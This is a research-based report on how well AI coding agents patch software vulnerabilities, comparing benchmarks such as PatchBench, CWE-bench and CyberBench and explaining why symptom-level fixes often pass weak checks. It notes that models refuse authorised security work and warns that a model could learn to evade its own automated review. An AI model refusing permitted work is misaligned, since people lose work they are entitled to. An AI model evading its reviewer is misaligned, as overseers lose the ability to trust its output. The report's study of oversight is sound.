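# Can coding assistants be trusted to fix the vulnerabilities they find?

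## What counts as fixing a vulnerability, and who checks the fix?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow, such as reading another person's password. A patch, as used here, is a change to a program's source code that aims to remove a vulnerability. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of finding flaws, writing patches and checking each other's fixes. AI coding assistants, which are language models with tools to read, edit and run code, now do a growing share of this work, and an assistant that reports a flaw can go straight on to fix it. A reported flaw is fairly easy to confirm, but it is much harder to show that a patch has removed it, for reasons that predate AI. Most of those reasons appear in the case of Heartbleed, a flaw that people found and fixed.

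### Heartbleed, from discovery to release

OpenSSL is a free library that much of the internet uses to encrypt its traffic. In 2012 it gained the heartbeat, which lets either end of an encrypted connection check that the other end is still there. *RFC 6520* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) defines a heartbeat request as a type, a number stating the length of the payload, the payload, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver must send back an exact copy of the payload. If the stated length is too large for the message, the receiver must silently discard the message.

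OpenSSL's code left out that last check. It read the stated length and copied that many bytes into its reply, even if the message was shorter. So an attacker could send an almost empty request, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever lay next to the request in the server's memory. According to OpenSSL's security advisory, *SECADV 20140407* (2014), that memory could include private keys, account names and passwords.

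Programmers call this a buffer over-read, because the program reads past the end of a buffer, a stretch of memory that holds some data. The missing check is the root cause, the mistake in the code that makes the vulnerability possible. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards agency NIST, traces the chain from the missing check to a wrong size, then to a pointer beyond the end of the buffer, the over-read and the exposed data. It places the repair at the start of the chain. The two ends of the chain are about 25 lines apart in Heartbleed, but they can be much further apart. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an over-read in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, where the crash happens in the part that runs programs and the mistake is a wrong constant in the part that compiles them.

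Neel Mehta of Google's security team found Heartbleed first. The security firm Codenomicon found it separately by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Over-reads are hard for a fuzzer to detect because most of them don't crash the program, which continues with whatever bytes it read. Developers can catch them by building a sanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors as they happen, into a test version of the program. Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, tried this combination on the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL. He knew about the bug but tried not to use that knowledge. After about six hours, the fuzzer generated a message that made the heartbeat-handling function try to read 32,768 bytes, past the end of a 17,736-byte region, and the sanitizer reported the error.

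A message like that is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or short program that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it. Anyone who doubts the report can run the PoC.

The patch followed in April 2014, when Henson (2014) committed *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, a fix that Adam Langley and Bodo Möller had prepared. It compares the length of the record that arrived with the sum of one byte for the type, two for the length field, the stated payload length and 16 for the minimum padding, and discards the message if the sum is larger. The patch makes this comparison in two files because OpenSSL had two copies of the heartbeat code, one for TLS, the usual encryption protocol, and one for DTLS, a related protocol for connections that can lose packets. Both copies lacked the check.

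Bland (2014), in *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture*, points out that the change that introduced Heartbleed had passed code review, in which another programmer reads a change before it goes in, but had no tests. Bland later wrote unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of code, to reproduce the flaw and verify the fix. Such tests stay with the project and guard against regressions, in which something that worked before a change no longer works after it. A regression is silent if no existing test reports it. On 7 April, OpenSSL advised users to upgrade to the repaired version, 1.0.1g. A release repairs only the copies that adopt it, and in June Langley (2014) carried the same fix into BoringSSL, Google's variant of the library, for that reason.

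### What a correct patch has to do

Wheeler writes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a 2026 guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), that a fix should fully remove the vulnerability, introduce no others and leave the system's intended behaviour unchanged. A patch that closes only some of the routes to the flaw would not meet this standard.

A patch can fail on any one of these and satisfy the rest. If Henson had added the check only to the TLS file, a PoC sent over TLS would have stopped working, but the DTLS route would have stayed open. OpenSSL recommended upgrading, but its advisory said that people who could not upgrade at once could rebuild the library with heartbeats switched off. That workaround closes both routes but removes a feature that some users wanted.

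A patch can fix one flaw and add another. When Meta introduced AutoPatchBench, a set of patching tests, in April 2025, it described a C function that copies a user's text into an eight-byte buffer without checking the text's length. The repair copies at most seven characters and then writes a zero byte, which marks the end of a text in C. Without the zero byte, the patch would still stop longer inputs from overflowing the buffer, but the next line, which prints the text, could read past the buffer's end.

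Human programmers get this wrong too, even at companies with every reason to get it right. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, reviewed 24 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before a fix was available. Six were closely related to vulnerabilities already public. Stone, who worked at Google's Project Zero, calls a patch complete only if it prevents any exploitation of the flaw and covers every variant of it in the code. She reports that vendors often blocked only the path used by the proof-of-concept exploit. After Microsoft patched a flaw in Internet Explorer's old script engine in 2019, even the original proof of concept still worked. Microsoft issued a second patch in November, but by January 2020 attackers were using a version of the exploit that differed only in how the script referred to a function's arguments.

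It is hard to verify that a fix closes every route because that is a claim about all inputs. For Heartbleed, it means that no message of any length, over TLS or DTLS, can make OpenSSL read past the end of a request. One counterexample would disprove this, but a passing test confirms it only for the message tested. The length field alone can hold 65,536 values, and a PoC tries one of them. More tests leave fewer possible counterexamples, but ordinary testing can't rule them all out.

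A single proof of concept (PoC) is enough to prove a vulnerability report, because the report claims only that some bad input exists. Blocking that PoC is weak evidence that a fix works, since other inputs may still trigger the flaw. A fix must also preserve the program's behaviour and add no new flaws, which are claims about all inputs too. Meta notes that deciding whether two programs behave identically is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can do it for every pair of programs. Mathematicians and engineers can still prove things about particular programs, but it takes effort.

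### How people and machines test a patch

Whatever decides that a patch passes or fails is a test oracle. It may be a PoC, a test suite or a human reviewer. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, match four automatic oracles to the question that each one answers; Shen and colleagues and Meta add comparison with a reference patch, a fix that people have checked and that serves as the standard for others. From weakest to strongest, with Heartbleed as the example:

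| Oracle | Question | A bad patch that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The program builds | Is the code still valid? | One that changes nothing |
| The PoC no longer works | Does this one input still trigger the flaw? | A length check in the TLS code only, if the PoC uses TLS |
| The old tests pass | Does everything the project already tested still work? | One that never answers a heartbeat, since no test covered heartbeats |
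| The maintainers' new tests pass | Does the code do what its maintainers intended on inputs near the flaw? | One that fails in a case the maintainers did not think of |
| Behaviour matches a reference patch | Does the program act like a properly repaired one on many inputs? | One that differs only on inputs outside the sample |

A patch is plausible if it compiles and passes the available tests, even if it is incorrect. How flawed a plausible patch could still be depends on which of the checks in the table were run, and success rates for AI-written patches fall sharply as the checks get stronger.

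The maintainers' new tests, also called developer's tests, are the ones a project's maintainers added with their own fix. They matter because they are often the only description of the intended behaviour that a machine can run. Le and colleagues give an example from PHP, whose `range()` function builds a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed PHP because the code treated a mixed pair of inputs as two strings. One possible fix corrects the faulty condition, and another adds a guard that raises an error unless both inputs are strings. Both stop the crash and pass PHP's old test suite. But the guard also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a valid call that should return a list of numbers. Only the maintainers' new test, which checks the exact output of that call, exposes this regression.

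Comparing the agent's patch with a reference patch is a broader check. Shen and colleagues run harmless inputs through the program with each patch and require the same output from both. Meta uses a debugger to compare the values of variables inside the two patched programs. Neither method proves that a patch is correct. In a trial of Meta's method, security experts reviewed 44 patches and rejected 7 of the 12 that had passed the comparison. The reference patch can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues audited all of theirs by hand after finding that changes labelled as security fixes do not always remove the root cause.

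The developer's tests and reference patches in the bottom two rows of the table exist only after somebody has fixed the vulnerability. Researchers who replay old vulnerabilities have them, but an assistant that has just found a new vulnerability does not, and neither do the people who must decide whether to accept its patch. Those people have a build, a PoC, the old tests, any new tests they or the assistant write, and their own reading of the code.

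### Where the same model can turn up twice

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. In the usual setup, as Le and colleagues describe it, surrounding software lets the model run commands, edit files and sometimes use a web browser. The model issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it declares the job done or reaches its step limit. To patch a vulnerability, it starts with a description of the flaw, the vulnerable source code and perhaps a PoC.

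An agent can take over some or all of the stages in the Heartbleed story. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes a mixed case, Google's pipeline for open-source projects. A conventional fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, finds the crash. An agent named CodeMender then looks for the root cause and writes the patch. Automatic checks confirm that the result compiles, resolves the crash and passes the functional tests. Finally, a Google engineer reads it, a step the company calls "a temporary measure".

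Without an engineer involved, one model could find and report the flaw, write the PoC, write the patch and its tests, and review all of it. Part of this is already routine at OpenAI. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that an automatic reviewer examines every proposed code change there, and that the same underlying model both generates and reviews code in Codex, the company's coding assistant. They argue that checking code can take less work than writing it, because producing a correct change may require a broad search, while refuting a change may require only one well-chosen guess and a test of it. They also warn that the model could learn to evade its own checks and that programmers could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

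Bland argued a decade earlier that a unit test states the intended behaviour a second time, by example, so a bug gets through only if the same mistake appears in both the code and the test. This protection depends on mistakes in the two being independent. If a model gets the root cause of a vulnerability wrong, it may well produce a patch for the wrong problem, a test that the patch passes, and an approving review. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, advised in July 2026 against relying on one model for this reason, because it will tend to view code "through the exact same lens". The company proposes using one model to find vulnerabilities and a different one to validate them.

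In same-model review, the model that wrote a patch also reviews it, either in the same conversation or a new one. Cross-model review uses a different model, usually from another developer. Switching models helps only to the extent that the two models miss different problems. If they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would predict, their errors are correlated, and the second review provides less assurance than it seems to.

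### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided, often with the help of other AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two usual formulations. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making limited human oversight go far enough in training AI models. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz applied the idea to programming, saying that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

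Security patches are a useful case to study because mistakes in them can expose passwords and keys, as Heartbleed did, and because there are many of them. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) describes attacks, reports and fixes all speeding up. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme that sends security engineers to help open-source projects, is based on the observation that maintainers face more reports with the same limited time.

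Automatic tests can only partly check a patch. A proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) and a test suite can show whether the patch stops a known attack and passes existing tests, but a reviewer must judge whether it blocks other routes to the flaw and preserves intended behavior that nobody wrote down. For old vulnerabilities, researchers can tell good reviewers from bad ones by asking a model or a person to review a patch, then comparing the verdict with a developer's test or a reference patch that the reviewer never saw.

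## How many AI-written patches survive thorough testing?

On PatchBench, one of the strictest published tests of AI-written patches, the best coding agent stopped the original attack in 97% of tasks, but its patch passed every check in only 59%. Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland released the set of 213 C and C++ tasks in September 2026. As far as they could tell, none of the six earlier sets they compared it with combines extra attack inputs, a comparison with the output of a properly repaired program, and the project's own unit tests.

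### Building the tasks

The tasks come from ARVO, a public collection of old vulnerabilities in open-source projects. For each one, ARVO supplies a PoC, a way to run it, and the developers' own patch. When a sanitizer catches a memory error, its report includes a crash trace, which lists the function that was running, the function that called it, and so on back to the start of the program. An agent can often stop the crash by adding a check to one of the listed functions. Shen and colleagues wanted vulnerabilities that an agent could not locate just by reading the report, so they kept only tasks in which the developers had made their repair in a function that is not on the list.

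They also required some distance between the repair and the crash. They ran each PoC and recorded the set of active functions when the program first reached the code that the developers later repaired (P) and again when it crashed (C). The overlap is the number of functions in both sets divided by the number in either, or ρ = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|. A task qualified only if ρ was at most 1/2. For example, if each set has six functions and they share four, there are eight different functions in total, so ρ is 4/8 and the task just qualifies.

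An agent might reproduce the old patch from its training data. To make that less useful, the researchers moved each vulnerability into newer code. They reversed the developers' patch to put the flaw back, and searched the project's history for the newest version where this worked. The program still had to compile, the PoC had to cause the same sanitizer error, and the original patch had to stop it. They then rewrote the surrounding code so that the old patch no longer fit, without changing what the code does, for example by renaming variables, restructuring loops or moving a condition into its own function.

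Finally, they turned the developers' patches into reference patches, dropping any task whose patch had missed the root cause. For example, in Skia, a graphics library, the change that ARVO lists as the fix for a buffer overflow only altered how the fuzzer's inputs were laid out, which stopped the PoC from working. More often, the developers' patch fixed the flaw but also made other changes, which the researchers removed. The final set covers 32 projects and 16 types of weakness.

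This selection should make PatchBench harder than a random sample of memory errors. In SEC-bench, an earlier set of 300 C and C++ tasks, the developers' fix lies outside the crash trace in only 92. The PatchBench scores therefore describe a difficult class of vulnerability, not the success rate of AI patches in general.

### Checking a patch

Shen and colleagues produced their test inputs by fuzzing each vulnerable program twice, for ten minutes each time. They first used a directed fuzzer, ConcFuzz, which follows the original PoC's path through the program up to some branch and then departs from it. This gives many inputs that run nearly the same code as the PoC. They then ran the project's ordinary fuzzer, which explores the program more widely. Most of the new crashing inputs came from the directed fuzzer, which found a median of 33 per vulnerability, compared with 4 for the ordinary one.

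They ran every input on the vulnerable program and on the same program with the reference patch. Inputs that crashed only the vulnerable program went into a crashing set, along with the original PoC. Inputs that caused no sanitizer error in either went into a harmless set. An agent's patch has to pass four checks:

1. No input in the crashing set causes a sanitizer error. The patched program may either reject the input or process it safely.
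2. No harmless input causes a sanitizer error, since that would mean the patch had added a flaw.
3. On the harmless inputs, the program's final output matches the output with the reference patch. Depending on the project, the output may be a decoded value, a parsed object or a file.
4. The program passes every unit test that it passes with the reference patch.

The first check tests security, and the other three test whether the program still behaves as it should. The researchers compared each patched program with the repaired program because a correct fix sometimes has to change the vulnerable program's behavior. Some programs give different outputs for the same input, so the researchers ran the reference version three times and dropped any input whose output changed.

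### Results on PatchBench

Each agent received the source code, the PoC, the sanitizer's report, and commands to compile the program and rerun the PoC. It had a budget of $5 per task and no web access. Its instructions were to fix the root cause, introduce no new vulnerabilities and keep the program functionally correct. An agent could keep editing until the PoC failed, which helps explain the high scores in the first column below, but it had no access to the fuzzed inputs. The table gives scores as percentages of the 213 tasks for seven of the eleven agents that Shen and colleagues tested.

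| Agent and model | Original PoC stopped | All crashing inputs stopped | Behaviour preserved | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
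| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol produced patches that stopped the PoC in 207 of 213 tasks (97.2%), but only 126 (59.2%) passed every check. The other 81, about 39% of the 207, failed a stricter check. In 33 of these, a related input still crashed the program. The remaining 48 stopped every crashing input but failed at least one check on normal behaviour.

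Across the eleven agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the PoC and 45.3% passed every check, so testing with the PoC alone overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. On average, 95.7% of patches caused no new memory errors on harmless inputs, but only 75.5% left the program's output unchanged and 79.9% passed its unit tests.

PoC results are also a poor guide to which agent is better. OpenHands, an open-source agent, stopped the PoC in 96.2% of tasks with GPT-5 and 98.1% with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference on the full set of checks was sixteen points. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same agent stopped far fewer PoCs than with GPT-5 but solved slightly more tasks. Newer models seem to write better patches here, though Le and colleagues found only marginal improvement from newer models when they used maintainers' tests on 112 bugs in C/C++, Go and Rust.

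Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.3% on SEC-bench, which counts a patch as a success if it stops the single PoC. The agent did equally well on PatchBench by that standard, so moving the flaws into altered code did not make the attacks harder to stop. Its PatchBench score drops to 59% only under the stricter checks. It is unknown how many of the SEC-bench patches would pass those checks. The share could be larger, since most SEC-bench flaws have their fix closer to the crash.

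Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent. Raising the spending cap made little difference when Shen and colleagues reran three agents at $25 per task, five times the original cap. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 59.2% to 61.5% by $15 and then stopped improving. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%. By then almost every run finished before hitting the cap, but many of the patches were wrong.

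Specialised systems did no better. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for programs that find and patch vulnerabilities. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Buttercup solved 42.7% of the tasks and RoboDuck 29.6%, well below Codex with the same model. Shen and colleagues attribute this to designs that suited weaker models. For example, one component of Atlantis confines every patch to a single function. In 23.5% of the tasks, Buttercup's search component failed to find the relevant code and the system produced no patch.

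*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, by Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, reports that the choice of model mattered more than the software around it, which typically changed the result by a few patches. Even with the best combination of model and software, about 20% of the patches passed the automatic checks but were wrong.

### How the patches failed

In 41 of Codex's 81 failures, the agent treated only the symptom, adding a bounds check, a null check or an early return near the crash. This blocked the PoC but left other ways to reach the flaw. Shen and colleagues found the same thing in 47 of 87 failures for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and in 39 of 72 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before the point where it overflowed, but the bad values could still reach other arrays further on.

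Other patches stopped the crashes but changed what the program does. Assimp, a library that loads 3D models, had a loop that could skip a face of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented an overflow but changed the number of faces the program returned. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, Buttercup deleted the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. A smaller group added checks so broad that they also rejected valid inputs.

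### Could a correct patch fail the test?

Two programmers can repair the same flaw in different ways, so a test written for one particular repair will fail other good patches. This happened in *PatchEval* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on real vulnerabilities. Some of its tests depended too closely on how the maintainers had written their fix. Wei, Zeng and colleagues revised the tests in July 2026 and published new results in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026).

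The risk is smaller in PatchBench, where a patch can differ from the reference in every line as long as the program produces the same output. The output check is still the one most open to this objection, so Shen and colleagues recounted without it. The solved rate rose by 8.1 points on average, and by 8.5 points, or 18 patches, for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers read all 18 patches and judged none of them valid, because 15 repaired the wrong part of the program and 3 rejected valid inputs. Even if they misjudged all 18, Codex would have solved 144 of the 213 tasks, or 68%, which is still far below 97%.

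Their review is not fully conclusive, because they read only the Codex patches that failed the output check but passed every other check. They could have missed a sound patch that also failed a unit test.

Another test provides some evidence that unusual fixes can pass. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a patch must also match the maintainers' fixed version on inputs that the agent never sees. Three models passed a task on OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, with small changes to one file, although the maintainers had changed two other files. Vals AI's less reassuring interpretation is that a local patch can pass because it blocks the path to the crash, whereas the maintainers chose a broader rule.

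PatchBench also makes that second kind of error. Shen and colleagues reviewed accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's left part of the root cause in place. The fuzzed inputs had not exercised the parts of the program that these patches affected. Taking 7.1% off Codex's 126 successes leaves about 117, or 55% of the tasks.

### Other languages and other tasks

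Success rates vary widely with what the agent knows and which tests the patch must pass. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 193 of 230 vulnerabilities (83.9%) on the revised PatchEval, but the same agent and model scored 59.2% on PatchBench. PatchEval covers vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, and gives the agent a written description of each one. Its tests mainly check whether an attacker can still exploit the vulnerability. They are strict enough that some of the projects' official fixes may fail them, according to *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities*.

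Developers often have to fix a vulnerability without a PoC or an accurate classification of the flaw. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *ExploreRepair*. In their system, three agents each investigate a different aspect of the vulnerability and propose a repair, and the system then combines their findings. It succeeded in 39.6% of PatchEval cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and 71.6% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

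ZeroDayBench, a set of 22 critical vulnerabilities from early 2026, tests the same model with five different amounts of information about the flaw. According to figures collected by the Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 12.8% of attempts when it had to find the flaw itself, 32.9% when it was told the type of weakness, and 95.7% with full guidance. A high score for fixing flaws that someone has already explained is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can fix flaws it has to find first.

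*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest scores. It tested twelve models on 23 Python vulnerabilities. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed five (21.7%), even though a patch only had to stop the original exploit. But the models were older, saw only the files that contained the flaw, and had to find it and write a patch in one attempt, without running anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not find the flaw in 14 of the 23 cases. DeepSeek V3 declared the code safe or produced no patch in 87% of cases.

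Wang and colleagues then let some of the models work as agents that could explore the code in several steps. DeepSeek V3 now gave up in only 26% of cases and fixed six vulnerabilities instead of three, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had fixed without tools. Part of this gain came from filtering dangerous inputs, which blocks the exploit but may not remove the root cause. Results for most of the other models changed little. These results show what models could do in 2025, and agents in late 2026 do much better.

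The broadest recent test, *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026), inserted new vulnerabilities into real open-source programs. Its 250 tasks cover eight languages and 185 types of weakness. The agent is told what the program is for and what kind of attacker to expect, but not what the flaw is, where it is, or how many places need a repair. It has an hour to find and fix everything. A patch scores 1 if it blocks the exploits and the program still passes its functional tests, and 0 otherwise.

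Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of attempts, Muse Wonder in 66.1%, Gemini 4 Argon in 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57.6% and cost four cents per attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. Each agent made four attempts at every task. Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 tasks and had mixed results on another 66, about a quarter of the tasks. In those mixed cases, trying again helps only if there is a way to tell good patches from bad ones.

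The results also depend on the language and the kind of flaw. The best score was 75.0% in C and C++ (Opus 5.5) and 58.6% in Python (Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra, tied). GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5% on flaws in cryptography and secret handling. No agent scored above 58.3% on flaws where a program trusts a request it should not. Memory errors, the focus of PatchBench and SEC-bench, are only one of the ten groups of weaknesses in CWE-bench.

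Agents score higher on CWE-bench than on PatchBench, even though they have to find the flaw in CWE-bench and start with a PoC in PatchBench. This may be because the CWE-bench models are newer, PatchBench is limited to flaws whose cause is far from the crash, and the two benchmarks check patches differently. For CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote exploits and functional tests for each task, then used panels of AI judges and human reviewers to find tests that were too strict or too lenient. They did not compare the patched program with a reference on fuzzed inputs, the check that caught many of the bad patches in PatchBench.

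| Test | What the agent knows | What a patch must pass | Best score and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | PoC and sanitizer report | The original PoC | 97.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| PatchEval, revised | Description of the flaw | Tests of whether the flaw is still exploitable | 83.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| CWE-bench | The program's purpose and likely attackers | Exploits and functional tests | 67.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 |
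| PatchBench | PoC and sanitizer report | Related crashing inputs, output comparison and unit tests | 59.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| VulnRepairEval | The files that contain the flaw | The original exploit | 21.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro (without tools) |

### Models newer than GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8

The newest models in the PatchBench results are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. For newer models, the most similar test is CyberBench, which Vals AI updated on 5 November 2026. Its 56 patching tasks mostly involve memory errors in C and C++ projects. The overall score also includes 60 tasks in which the model has to trigger a vulnerability, so it doesn't measure patching alone.

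Muse Wonder led with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0%, Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 76.3%. GPT-6 Sol scored less than two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on this mixture of tasks. Some of the lower scores are hard to interpret because Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, and some companies' models refuse security work even in an authorised test. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 41.1%, although it was among the leaders on CWE-bench.

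Scores were much lower on unpublished vulnerabilities. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) built tests in five private software environments, some of which contained flaws that they had reported to the developers but that were still unpatched. They graded each repair from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and required the software to keep working. GPT-6 Sol averaged about 0.28 over 28 repairs. Across seven other combinations of agent and model, including some with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average ranged from 0.50 in the easiest environment to zero in two others.

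The same researchers also tested the models on 209 published memory errors. GPT-5.5 repaired 178 (85%) and Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 120 (57%). The gap between results on public and private flaws does not isolate how much models rely on what they have already seen, because the private environments involve different software and a repair of a published flaw only had to build and stop the known exploit.

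In a separate experiment, Heldt and colleagues had agents take turns attacking and defending the same software. They looked at 524 stretches of the defenders' work in which the original exploit had stopped working and the researchers had tried at least one other exploit. In 92 of them, about 18%, another exploit succeeded. In some of those stretches, the defender was still partway through a repair, so the 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches.

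## Why can a patch stop the exploit and leave the flaw?

An attack on a program usually takes several steps. A mistake in the code produces a bad value, the program carries that value somewhere else, and an operation there does the damage. A patch that blocks the last step stops the attack, but the mistake still produces bad values, which may do damage elsewhere. Shen and colleagues trace this for CVE-2022-1276, the over-read in mruby caused by a wrong constant.

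### A guard in the wrong half of mruby

mruby runs a Ruby program in two stages. A compiler translates the program into simple instructions called bytecode, and a virtual machine then carries them out. When the program calls a function, both halves have to follow the same rule about where the arguments go. If there are 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a numbered slot that the virtual machine can read. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array (a list) and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine looks at the number of arguments to decide which case it has. At 15 or more, it treats the first register as a pointer to an array.

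The mistake affects certain assignments, including some that replace part of a string. Besides their ordinary arguments, these carry a keyword argument and the value to be assigned. The compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, because the two extras bring the total to 15. One line of the compiler correctly sets the limit to 13, but a later line tests for 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler leaves all 15 unpacked. The virtual machine then treats whatever is in the first register, such as a plain number, as the address of an array and reads memory it should not.

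The developers corrected the test in the compiler. An agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point where the program crashed. The patched code makes sure that the first argument is an array before unpacking.

In the PoC it isn't one, so the virtual machine skips the unpacking and the sanitizer reports no error. But the agent changed only one of the virtual machine's several routines for reading arguments. A similar assignment to a slice of an array instead of a string uses a different routine and still causes an over-read.

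Some inputs also give wrong answers without a crash. If the first of the 15 arguments is an array, it passes the agent's check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it held the whole argument list. The assignment then uses the wrong arguments. A sanitizer can't detect this, because every memory access is valid. The developers' patch prevents both problems because the compiler now packs the arguments whenever the virtual machine will unpack them.

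### Editing where the program crashed

On SEC-bench, 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the crash trace. This alone doesn't indicate a problem, because the developers usually made their fix there too. But in the 92 tasks where the developers' fix was elsewhere, 64% of the agent's patches both changed a function on the trace and stopped the PoC.

Some of those patches may be sound, since a flaw can have more than one good repair. Shen and colleagues also compared patches from three leading agents with the reference patches in PatchBench, where every reference fix lies off the trace. About 40% scored zero for similarity, which the researchers interpret to mean that the agents edited entirely different places.

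Linux kernel crashes get similar repairs. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) describes three kinds of patch that stop a kernel crash without being equivalent to the developers' fix. Some return early, so the kernel never reaches the check that failed. Others set a variable to a valid value when the kernel should have returned an error code. A third group leaves related data or error handling inconsistent. The paper also reports 52 bugs that an agent using Gemini 3 Pro failed to solve in ten runs. One of the two main patterns in these failures was a partial fix, after which the same PoC caused a different crash in the same component.

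### Escaping characters in Spring AI

Shallow repairs also occur where there is no memory error. Spring AI is a Java library for building applications that use language models. One of its components, SimpleVectorStore, stores documents and lets an application filter them by a property such as country or year. It writes the filter as an expression in SpEL, a small programming language, which an evaluator then runs. According to Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026), if the application let users supply the property's name, an attacker could enter SpEL code instead and run arbitrary code.

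1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could repair this flaw and five others. For Spring AI, both models often escaped selected characters in the user's input, marking them so that the evaluator reads them as ordinary text. This may block the malicious string in the PoC, but the evaluator is as powerful as before, and an attacker may find a string that the escaping does not cover. 1Password says the correct fix is to replace the evaluator with a restricted one, so that safety no longer depends on recognising every dangerous input.

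Cause and symptom are harder to separate in the Spring case than in mruby. The title of Spring's advisory attributes the flaw to an "unescaped filter key", so escaping the key looks like the natural fix. 1Password applies a stricter standard and calls a patch fragile if it blocks the path to a dangerous operation but leaves the operation in place. More than a third of the patches that had counted as closing a vulnerability were fragile by this standard. That share is approximate because language models graded the patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that the automated grades agreed with the researchers' own review 65.9% of the time.

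*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers applications in which a language model's output reaches something sensitive, such as a database or a web page. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program, HTML written by the model went to a chat window with its safety filter switched off, so an attacker could plant a script there. Agents tended to repair such flaws by checking generated database queries for particular keywords, or by cleaning the HTML in one message path. Between 27.1% and 44.4% of the failed patches passed the regression tests but not the security tests. The agents had more trouble covering every route from the model's output to the sensitive operation than recognising the vulnerability.

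### Partial fixes by type of flaw

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) analysed 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each vulnerability and one attempt lost to a timeout. The model was given the vulnerable code and the name of the weakness, and had to return corrected code without running anything. It was an older model, identified as Gemini 2.0 Flash in the paper's introduction but as Gemini 3.0 Flash in its description of the set-up.

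Only 79 patches (24.8%) compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the project's functional tests. Another 164 (51.4%) compiled but neither stopped the exploit nor passed the tests, 42 (13.2%) did not compile, and one stopped the exploit but broke something else. The 33 patches (10.3%) that passed the functional tests but left the program exploitable are the most dangerous, because a project without a security test would accept them.

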